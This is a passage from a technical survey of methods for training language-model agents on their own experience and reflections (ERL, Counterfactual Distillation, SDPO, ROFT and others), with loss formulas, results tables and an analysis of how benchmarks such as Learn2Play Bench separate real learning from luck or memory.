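This is the same formula as for fine-tuning, except that the agent could read e when it chose a′, and h does not contain e. In the example, when the sampled action is "use lamp", the student's loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 at the start and 0.22 once the student assigns that action a probability of 80%.

The formula contains no check on whether the lesson is good. If the lesson is "go to desk 1", the student learns to walk to desk 1 in every room, and once trained in, this habit can't be removed by deleting a line from a memory file. A smaller problem is that the teacher's written reasoning may refer to a lesson the student cannot see. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model rewrite its lesson-guided maths solutions without such references before training on them.

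### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, guard against bad lessons by copying only retries that succeeded. Each round of training has five steps:

1. **Attempt.** The agent tries the task x, and the environment returns text feedback and a reward.
2. **Reflect.** If the reward is low, the agent writes a reflection. It can see the attempt, the feedback, and reflections that led to successful retries earlier in training.
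3. **Retry.** The agent tries again with the reflection in its context.
4. **Reinforce.** GRPO updates the weights on both attempts and on the reflection, which gets the same reward as the retry.
5. **Distil.** The agent trains to produce the successful retry from x alone.

With y₂ for the retry and r₂ for its reward, the distillation loss is

L(θ) = −Σ 1[r₂ > 0] log π(y₂ | x; θ)

where 1[r₂ > 0] is 1 if the retry earned a reward and 0 if it did not.

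This filter removes advice that didn't help, but it would pass the mug retry, in which the agent went straight to desk 1 because it already knew where the lamp was. Without the lesson, the student can't know the lamp's location, so copying the retry would teach it to guess. These guesses should roughly cancel out over many rooms, but might not if there are few training tasks.

The experiments use HotpotQA with a search tool and two grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can leave a box permanently stuck. Shi and colleagues gave the agent no rules for either game. To keep the computation equal, the agent made ten attempts per task with GRPO alone, and five first attempts and five retries with the new method. The second-to-last column shows the new method without the memory of earlier reflections,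 and the last column shows it with the raw record of the failed attempt in place of a written reflection.

| Model and task | GRPO alone | Full method | No memory | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
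| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The jump from 0.06 to 0.87 on Sokoban is so large partly because GRPO alone learned almost nothing, as one would expect when nearly every group of attempts fails outright. A guided retry can then supply the first successes. But most of the jump did not require a written lesson, since showing the agent its failed attempt with a general instruction to do better raised the score to 0.59. Frozen Lake is better evidence that the reflections help, at least with Qwen3-4B, which, without them, did worse than plain GRPO. Olmo without reflections still beat plain GRPO there, but by less than with them.

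Keeping old reflections made little difference in most comparisons, and Olmo did slightly better on Sokoban without them. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak model's early, inaccurate reflections may stay in memory and mislead it later. Their ablations all keep the distillation step, so it is unclear how much that step adds to the reinforcement learning.

### Counterfactual Distillation

A retry from the start can differ from the first attempt in dozens of places, and only one of them may matter. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead retries from the step where it thinks it went wrong. Every few steps, or after a failure, it names such a step, t, and writes a short lesson about it. The harness resets the environment and replays the agent's actions up to that point. The agent then chooses a new action a′ with the lesson in view and carries on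 from there. Further reflections can branch off the new path, so the attempts form a tree. In the mug episode, a good place to branch would be just after the agent picked up the mug.

Training then removes the lesson:

L(θ) = −Σ log π(a′ | h; θ) − β Σ log π(a | h; θ)

The first sum covers the revised actions, each paired with the history h that preceded it. The second covers the actions in successful trajectories, which the agent trains on so that it doesn't lose abilities it already had. The coefficient β sets the weight of the second sum. The first sum includes revised actions whether or not the new branch succeeded, so the protection against bad advice is weaker than in Shi and colleagues' method.

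Ge and colleagues started from models they had already trained with GRPO. They measured pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@128, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in 128 attempts. The first four rows use Qwen2.5-7B, and the last, a programming-contest benchmark, uses Qwen2.5-72B.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, then distilled | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, then distilled |
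|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Sokoban | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| CodeContests | 20.5% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 47.9% |

The agent could solve more tasks at least occasionally, but on most of these benchmarks it did not become more reliable. Its success rate with one try per task (Pass@1) rose by 6.4 points on Sokoban and by less than one point on ScienceWorld, and fell on the other three. Alternating the method with further GRPO training raised Pass@1 to 78.7% on Sokoban, against 70.7% for continued GRPO alone, and to 74.3% on WebShop, against 71.2%. This fits the strengths of the two methods, since distillation introduces new actions and GRPO makes the successful ones more frequent. However, the alternating runs seem to have added distillation cycles to the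 same number of GRPO steps, so they may also have used more computation.

In an ablation, Ge and colleagues trained two copies of the agent on the same revised actions, one with the lesson in the training context and one without it. On Sokoban, the copy trained without the lesson scored 65.3% on single attempts (Pass@1) and the other scored 60.2%. On WebShop, the two were within about half a point of each other on Pass@1 but 4.4 points apart on Pass@128. So an agent that trains on a good action with the lesson in its context does not fully learn to take that action without the lesson.

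Counterfactual Distillation also shows a small sign of transfer. Training Llama3-70B on CodeContests with GRPO lowered its score on MBPP, a different set of Python problems, by 4.2 points. After Counterfactual Distillation, its score was higher than the original model's.

The method needs an environment that the harness can rewind exactly, which is possible with simulated households and puzzles but not with real emails.

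### Correcting the agent's own outputs

Both methods so far train the student on actions that the teacher chose, so like other forms of imitation they give no guidance in situations that only the student reaches. Another family of methods has the student act and the teacher mark each step. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the loss:

L(θ) = Σ π(a | h; θ) log [ π(a | h; θ) / π(a | h, e; θ₀) ]

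The average now runs over the student's own choices. In the mug example, walking away has a log ratio of log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, so the student does it too often. Using the lamp has a log ratio of log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, so the student does it too rarely. In practice, the harness computes this ratio for every token the student writes. A group of eight failures can therefore provide a detailed correction even though it gives GRPO no learning signal.

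The methods in this family differ mainly in what the teacher has in its context. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher lessons from past attempts. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a repeating cycle. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, the SDPO teacher reads feedback on the student's attempt and re-scores that attempt, so the agent does not have to try again. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) extends SDPO with lessons that persist across episodes.

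| Method | What the teacher reads | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy context distillation | Lessons from earlier attempts | One round, usually with a frozen teacher |
| Online Experiential Learning | Lessons from the agent's latest episodes | Collect episodes, extract lessons, distil, redeploy, repeat |
| SDPO | Feedback on this attempt, or a successful solution | Continuous, with the current model as its own teacher |
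| Procedural Memory Distillation | Feedback plus lessons about this problem and about problems in general | As in SDPO, with the lessons updated as training goes on |

Online Experiential Learning comes closest to an agent that improves in use. Users' copies of the agent record their episodes, and the developer trains on the recordings without access to the users' environments. For each recorded situation, the student writes only its next response, and the teacher scores it. No step uses a reward. On new Frozen Lake and Sokoban maps, the agent's success rate rose each round, and by the third round its responses on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

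Students trained this way can outperform their teachers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.3% of Frozen Lake maps untrained, 20.2% with lessons in its context, and 26.5% after distillation, without the lessons in its context. On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B rose from 9.4% untrained to 48.4% with lessons and 53.9% after distillation, although the last gain was seven maps out of 128. Dong and colleagues attribute such gains to extra practice, since training applies the lessons to many situations the teacher never had to handle.

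The distilled agent's performance depends heavily on the quality of the lessons. When Ye and colleagues first tested the candidate lessons and kept the best, the distilled Frozen Lake agent scored 38.3% instead of 26.5%. That selection needs scores, which a deployed agent may not have. They also found that a larger model's lessons helped smaller models when distilled into them, but made them worse when placed in their context. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from Opus's guidance in Evo-Harness.

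Training can damage other skills, and Ye and colleagues checked for this with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. When the student trained on Frozen Lake by having its own outputs corrected, its IFEval score barely changed, from 67.3% to 67.1%. Training it to copy the teacher's outputs lowered the score to 65.1%.

Extra information for the teacher does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) ran SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a benchmark of writing code for graphics processors. The agent scored 26.3% on average when the teacher's context included the results of running the code, and 30.4% when it did not. Scores were lower with this feedback in all three runs. The paper suggests that the benchmark's detailed rewards already contained what the feedback could add, so this may not apply to tasks graded only as pass or fail.

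### Early Experience

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train an agent on lessons and actions together. Their method is for environments that give no reward but have some expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action, and the harness carries out each one. The agent then compares the results and explains why the expert's choice was better.

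In an example from WebShop, the expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent's alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation given for the expert's choice is that the red shirt exceeds the $20 limit in the request. Respecting a price limit is useful for other purchases too, but the demonstration alone shows only a click on a blue shirt.

With c for the explanation and a for the expert's action, the loss is

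L(θ) = −Σ log π(c, a | h; θ) = −Σ [ log π(c | h; θ) + log π(a | h, c; θ) ]

The first term trains the lesson text, and the second trains the action that follows it. This is also a form of distillation, because the agent wrote c after seeing the results of both actions but trains to produce it from the history alone. It has to learn to anticipate the problem with the red shirt before clicking on it.

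The paper also tests a version with no lessons, called implicit world modelling, in which the agent first trains to predict what the environment will return after each action and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. Both versions beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three models under changed conditions. ALFWorld uses new rooms, while BFCLv3, a test of calling software tools, has missing tools, missing arguments or very long contexts. For SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching, the table shows a score for overlap with the correct answer instead of a success rate.

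| Benchmark and model | Imitation of experts | With reflections | With world modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| BFCLv3, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| BFCLv3, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SearchQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
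| SearchQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 50.7 | 49.6 |

These gains are useful, but they came on new instances and harder variants of familiar tasks, within the environment where the agent trained. Much of the problem also remains, since the 8-billion-parameter model with reflections still fell from 85.2% in ALFWorld's familiar rooms to 72.7% in new ones.

Lessons show no clear advantage over world modelling in this table. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that reflections help most when the available tools or arguments change, but on BFCLv3 this holds clearly only for the smallest model, and Qwen2.5-7B gained far more from predicting outcomes. Agents may learn more from seeing the consequences of their own actions than from explaining them.

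An 8-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% after it trained on justifications it had written for an expert's actions without trying any alternatives. When it trained on explanations based on observed results instead, it scored 58.2%. The obvious reason is that a model can always think of a plausible justification, and the first method never shows it evidence against that justification.

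The second procedure has a milder version of this fault, since the explanation always has to conclude that the expert was right, even when an alternative would have worked just as well. This happens more often as the agent compares more alternatives, and reflection worked best with two to four. The method also depends on demonstrations, but it can work with fewer. On WebShop, it beat imitation of the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations.

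### Training on the explanation alone

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), in which an agent attempts a software task and then writes a short explanation of what happened. The agent is prompted to give an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. It then trains to predict this explanation, but not the actions it took. Later attempts have no stored lessons or extra reflection step, so any benefit has to come through the weights.

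If h is the context containing the task, a shortened record of the attempt and any feedback, and y is the explanation, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log π(yⱼ | h, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over every token yⱼ of every explanation in the batch, and T is the number of those tokens. A mask excludes everything in h. Here is how that works on an invented fragment in which the agent tries to use a lamp that isn't there, treating each word as one token:

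| | use | lamp | Nothing | happens | Read | the | whole | list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | action | action | observation | observation | lesson | lesson | lesson | lesson |
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Counts in the loss | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −log probability | – | – | – | – | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The loss is (1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22) / 4 = 0.66. Without the mask, training would also make the agent more likely to use a nonexistent lamp. The first four words still influence training, because the model reads them when it predicts the last four.

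The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 software tasks. Each update used 64 attempts, successful or not, with four explanations for each. Light and colleagues chose tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which suits GRPO, the main method they compared against. They also adapted several earlier methods to the same model. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks were not used in training.

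| Method | What the agent trains on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.2% |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | Reflections and successful retries | 45.6% |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | Another model's critiques of the agent's attempts | 46.0% |
| Self-Critique Fine-Tuning | Its own critiques, together with revised solutions that passed | 46.8% |
| Simple Self-Distillation | Its own attempts, good and bad | 47.0% |
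| GRPO, 40 updates | Rewards | 48.0% |
| ROFT, 20 updates | Its own explanations | 49.2% |

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model solved 23.9% of tasks, and training with GRPO raised this to 25.3%. ROFT's score is 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% in its results section. The abstract appears to be wrong, because the appendix lists 212 of 731 tasks as solved, which is 29.0%.

ROFT solved 246 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and GRPO solved 240. That gap of 1.2 percentage points could easily be chance, because a score from 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. ROFT's lead was larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 27 tasks. With the bigger Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT solved 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GRPO solved 55.8%. ROFT seems to have done at least as well as GRPO in these tests.

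ROFT also trained the 4-billion-parameter model much faster than GRPO did. With ROFT, the model solved 49.0% after ten updates and 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. But ROFT's success on the training tasks peaked near the eighteenth update and then declined. Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations become repetitive as the agent meets the same tasks again.

### Do the explanations matter?

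Light and colleagues think that explaining an attempt improves the agent's understanding of it, and that a corrected assumption can then influence many later decisions. There is a reason to doubt this. In distillation, the teacher knows something that the student doesn't, and training closes the gap. In ROFT, the agent writes y in the context h and then trains to predict y in the same context. If it samples explanations with exactly the probabilities that it assigns to them, the average update is zero:

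Σ π(y | h) ∇ log π(y | h) = Σ ∇ π(y | h) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible explanations, and ∇ stands for the direction in which training would move the weights. Training on any one explanation would change the weights, but these changes cancel out on average because each explanation already appears with the probability the model assigns to it.

The cancellation is not exact in practice. Light and colleagues sampled explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which picks likely words slightly more often than the model's own probabilities would. Training on such samples makes a model's output more predictable, and the explanations did become more predictable during training. Some of the improvement could come from this effect, regardless of the explanations' content.

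Several of the paper's results would fit that account. Simple Self-Distillation, in which the agent copies its own attempts without any lessons or check for success, scored 47.0%. Its gain over the untrained model was more than half of ROFT's. Removing the final test verdict from the agent's context did not change the number of tasks solved, which stayed at 246. Light and colleagues suggest that the agent can tell how an attempt went from tests it ran itself. That is plausible, but the result would also be expected if the content of the explanations hardly mattered.

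They also varied who wrote the explanations:

| Version | Who makes the attempts | Who explains them | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | The agent as it learns | The agent as it learns | 49.2% |
| Frozen generator | The agent as it learns | The untrained model | 47.4% |
| Offline | The untrained model, once | The untrained model, once | 48.0% |

The paper interprets this as a sign that the same model should make the attempts and explain them. But the best and worst results differ by only nine tasks, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

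Other evidence suggests that the content of the explanations matters. In one variant, the prompt asked how the agent could have solved the task more directly. After about ten updates, that agent used 11.7% fewer tokens per attempt than an agent trained with the usual prompt, although nothing in the loss rewarded brevity. It is hard to see how a general increase in predictability would shorten the attempts. The agent trained with the variant prompt also solved slightly fewer of the training tasks, 58.4% against 61.6%.

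In another test, GPT-6 Astra labelled each turn of 254 recorded attempts as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32% of the correct turns more likely but only 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO had made 44% of the correct turns and 45% of the incorrect ones more likely, as expected, since it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. The gap under ROFT suggests that the agent learned which decisions were good, but it would also appear if correct turns were more probable to begin with and training favoured probable text.

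Training the agent on explanations attached to the wrong attempts would help separate these possibilities, but none of the reported comparisons does this.

If the content of the explanations does matter, wrong ones become a problem, because ROFT discards only those that are empty, failed or overlong. Light and colleagues acknowledge that a passing test does not show that the stated reason for the success is right. The two explanations they print in full also differ in how far they could generalise. In one, the agent had renamed a parameter in one function but missed the same name clash in another. The explanation recommends checking related functions whenever internal names might collide with a user's, which would be good advice in any codebase. The other follows a successful fix to a testing library called Pact, and the situation it gives for applying the lesson is the same bug in the same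 library.

ROFT also still depends partly on a verifier. The training needs no verdicts, but Light and colleagues used test results to choose the 767 tasks, and somebody has to measure success to know when to stop. All the experiments are in software engineering, where an agent can run code and read the errors. An agent that gets less informative feedback would have less to base its explanations on.

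### Starting from no successes

ROFT could be most valuable on tasks where every attempt fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the 4-billion-parameter agent on single tasks, each for 40 updates. The untrained agent had failed all 64 attempts on one task from the SymPy codebase and one from SymbiFlow. After training, the copies solved these tasks 1.75% and 3.29% of the time, respectively.

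An agent that fails a task 64 times in a row may still be able to solve it occasionally. With a true success rate of 1.75%, this would happen about a third of the time, and with a rate of 3.29%, about one time in eight. GRPO might also have made some progress, since at 1.75% about one in eight groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The SymbiFlow result is the stronger of the two because the success rate kept rising with further training, reaching 4.49% after 60 updates. A third task with no initial successes, from Django, peaked at 1.15% and fell back to 0.73%.

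The clearest improvement came on a Pylint task that the untrained agent had solved twice in 64 attempts. The agent's success rate reached 12% after 40 updates and later peaked at nearly 18%. All of these figures come from retrying the task the agent was training on, so they measure improvement on that task.

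## How do benchmarks test whether an agent has learned?

A self-improving agent's score can rise over a series of tasks without any learning, so the obvious test, checking whether the score rises, is not enough. The model may already have information about the environment from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, and need only a few episodes to start using it. The later tasks may be easier. The agent may also be lucky. Over 100 tasks, an agent that never learns and has a 50% chance of solving each one will still score at least ten percentage points higher in the second half than in the first about one time in six.

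The opposite error is possible too. If the tasks get harder, an agent can learn a lot while its score stays flat.

### Ruling out other explanations

Benchmark designers have a partial answer to each of these problems:

| Possible reason for a higher score | Design that tests for it |
|---|---|
| The model already knew the environment | Invent new rules, including some that contradict common sense |
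| The agent memorised details of past episodes | Test on held-out instances with the same rules and different details |
| The lessons fit only one type of task | Hold out whole task types, such as all the heating tasks in ALFWorld |
| Later tasks were easier | Run the same agent on the same series with its memory off |
| The agent was lucky | Repeat the whole series several times, starting with an empty memory |

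Running the agent with and without memory helps separate the effect of memory from other causes of improvement. If its success rate rises from 40% to 55% with memory and from 40% to 50% without it, memory accounts for five of the 15 percentage points gained. Both runs need the same model, harness and task order, because differences in these could also affect the success rates.

Repeated runs have to cover the whole series of tasks because results within a series are not independent. One bad lesson near the start can affect every later task, so a series of 100 tasks is in some ways closer to one observation than to 100.

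A benchmark with new rules tests learning only while those rules are unfamiliar to the agent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, warns that even carefully built datasets become vulnerable once developers train on data designed to target them.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these designs in 20 original text games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. An agent relying on what it has read about offices would therefore do badly.

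At each step, the agent reads a description and picks from a list of valid actions. The same actions always have the same results, and the game computes a score at the end of the episode. Agents cannot see the source code. They play five episodes of most games and ten episodes of the five hardest. Each game is run in three trials, and agents carry nothing over from one trial to the next.

Ten of the games are fixed, so the agent can memorise a map or a recipe. The other ten change their visible details between episodes but keep the underlying rule. In Poisoner, for example, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. "Serve the first dish" might work once, but "the king doesn't care about sourness" is useful with every menu.

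Li and colleagues convert scores to a scale on which 100 is the best known or estimated result for that game. They report four measures. Max is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the three trials, and Mean is the average over all episodes. The other two measure improvement. If T is the number of episodes, let k be the smaller of 3 and T/2, rounded down. Then

Learning Gain = (average of the last k scores) − (average of the first k scores)

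Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores. With yₜ for the score in episode t, and bars for averages, it is

Learning Slope = Σ (t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

For example, if an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60 over five episodes, k is 2. The last two scores average 57.5 and the first two average 25, so the Learning Gain is 32.5. For the slope, the mean episode number t̄ is 3 and the mean score ȳ is 43. The numerator is 105 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 10.5 points per episode.

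These measures have an awkward property, which two more invented agents illustrate:

| Scores in five episodes | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 55, 60 | 43 | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent finished learning after a single episode, which is surely better than taking four, but its gain and slope are lower than the first agent's. The third may have worked out the rules within its first episode, which gain and slope don't measure. A low gain is therefore a bad sign only when the Mean is also low. Slope also depends on the length of the series, since a steady climb from 20 to 60 has a slope of 10 over five episodes and 4.4 over ten.

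### Which agents learned most?

In the main comparison, eleven models ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents that lets a model run programs and keep files. Two models also ran in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows some of these results and those of college students who played the same games. The five hardest games count for half of each average.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
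|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
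| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the models tested in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. But Qwen's Learning Gain was only 2.2 points above Opus 5.5's, which is within the noise, since the variation between trials implies a standard error of about 3.4 points for that difference.

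The harness made a bigger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in Codex, its developer's harness. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to models being trained on their developers' harnesses and to those harnesses suiting the models' abilities, but they did not test this explanation. Each score reflects both the model and the harness, so runs in different harnesses are not a sound basis for ranking how well models learn.

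### Separating memory from everything else

A second set of experiments kept the model fixed and changed what it carried from one episode to the next. One version kept nothing, and another kept the complete history of actions and observations. The rest used methods that condense experience, such as Reflexion, ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory and EvoTest. EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a small program that extracts the state of the game.

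| What carries over | Kimi K3: Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Opus 5: Max | Mean | Learning Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 |
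| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | 4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 0.7 |

The first row shows why a run without memory is useful. Kimi K3 could not learn anything between episodes, yet its Max was 23 points above its Mean, because Max is the score of the luckiest of five or ten attempts. Opus 5's score without memory fell by 5.1 points over a series, so its gain of 11.4 with complete histories understates how much memory helped. After subtracting the change without memory, complete histories added 16.6 points for Kimi K3, 16.5 for Opus 5 and only 6.0 for GPT-5 Mini.

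With Kimi K3, complete histories came first on all four measures, although they tied with EvoTest on Mean and led it by less than a point on Max. With Opus 5, other methods came first on every measure. EvoTest had the best Max and Mean, ReasoningBank the largest gain and Reflexion the steepest slope. These results show that elaborate methods often fail to beat simply keeping complete histories, but they don't suggest that processing experience is generally harmful.

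EvoTest's result with Kimi K3 may illustrate the problem with Learning Gain. Its Mean was 16 points higher than without memory, but its Learning Gain was just 1.8. The agent may have learned quickly after the first episode, or the extra program may have helped it play well in ways unrelated to learning.

Li and colleagues also conclude that OpenCode performs better than these memory methods with the same model. That holds for Kimi K3 and Opus 5, but not for GPT-5 Mini, which had a lower Max and Mean in OpenCode than in any other set-up, including the one with no memory. GPT-5 Mini also had its largest Learning Gain in OpenCode, but a large gain is easier to achieve from a low start. Li and colleagues did not do a matching OpenCode run with memory off, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from memory and how much from being able to run calculations and check plans during an episode.

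### How agents get stuck

Recorded games help explain the scores. In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make gems, which they can combine again into more valuable ones. One EvoTest agent combined jade with opal and got slag. Its revised prompt then banned all combinations at that level and the next, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three games.

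Li and colleagues suggest that complete histories protect against this mistake, because the agent can return to the evidence and see how little there was. This is plausible, but a history helps only if the agent looks at it again. In another GemForge game, Opus 5 made a similar mistake in OpenCode, even though its earlier episodes remained available in the session. After one failure it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426.

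An agent can also learn the rules and still play badly. In Haunted Inn, the player must give guests rooms without breaking hidden taboos. In one episode, Opus 5 discovered that actors and scholars must not be neighbours and that a guest with a lantern must not have the room with a mirror. But it then gave each arriving guest any room that was safe at the time, and had no safe room left for the last actor. In the next episode, it planned ahead and kept some rooms free. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the improved plan is better evidence of learning than the higher score.

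A low score in such a game could mean that the agent didn't discover the rules or that it couldn't use them. *DiG-bench* (2026), another collection of hidden-rule games, gave Gemini agents the true rules in some runs to help distinguish these causes. If an agent still fails when it knows the rules, the problem is in its planning or execution.

### Comparing agents with people

The best student in each game had a higher Max than any agent, at 84.3. But this figure uses the highest scorer among 21 to 30 players in each game, while an agent's figure is an average over three trials. Picking the best of two dozen agent trials would raise the agents' scores too. The average student reached 43.6, below every agent configuration in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, and even below the agents with no memory between episodes.

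The two groups also played under different conditions, since OpenCode agents could write programs but the students could not use code or AI tools. This mattered in Model Auditor, where the player tests an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's hidden coefficients and scored 100 in its last two episodes. The top two students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first episodes and almost none by the end.

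Li and colleagues argue that people explore more than agents do. In the fixed games, they compared the top three students with Opus 5 under the six memory conditions. The similarity between actions in consecutive episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. When a student's score dropped, the very next episode was that student's best so far in 33% of cases. For agents, the share was 22%.

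The evidence for better recovery is weak. The student figure is based on 13 out of 39 cases, and the students were selected because they had reached high peaks. The agent figure includes runs with no memory, which had no earlier experience to recover with. The difference in repetition is based on more data (150 pairs of episodes for students and 918 for agents), but changing one's actions is not always useful exploration.

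### When the details change

For each of the ten changing games, Li and colleagues made a control version that repeats the same instance, to measure how much learning depends on familiar details. Agents played ten episodes of both versions.

| Agent | Learning Slope, same instance | Learning Slope, changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
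| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Seven of the nine agents that Li and colleagues tested in this way improved more slowly when the details changed. This is probably not because later instances were harder, since Opus 5 without memory, run in a separate harness, had almost the same slope in both versions (−0.49 and −0.41). Sonnet 5's slope was less than half as steep when the details changed, which suggests that much of what it learned in the repeated version was specific to one instance.

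The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which improved slightly faster in the changing version, though three trials per game are too few to draw conclusions from such small differences. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of improvement was about half as high in the changing version, so this weakness depends on the harness.

The tenth SynergyCorp episode illustrates what the better agents carried over from earlier episodes. Three agents faced the same new bosses, with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicate which actions that boss likes. It acted on this at once and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested every new boss from scratch and scored 67.

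In three of its five Poisoner episodes, GPT-5 Mini took the cruder approach of serving whatever was first on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. This is much the same error as going to desk 1 in a new room.

### Grading the lesson itself

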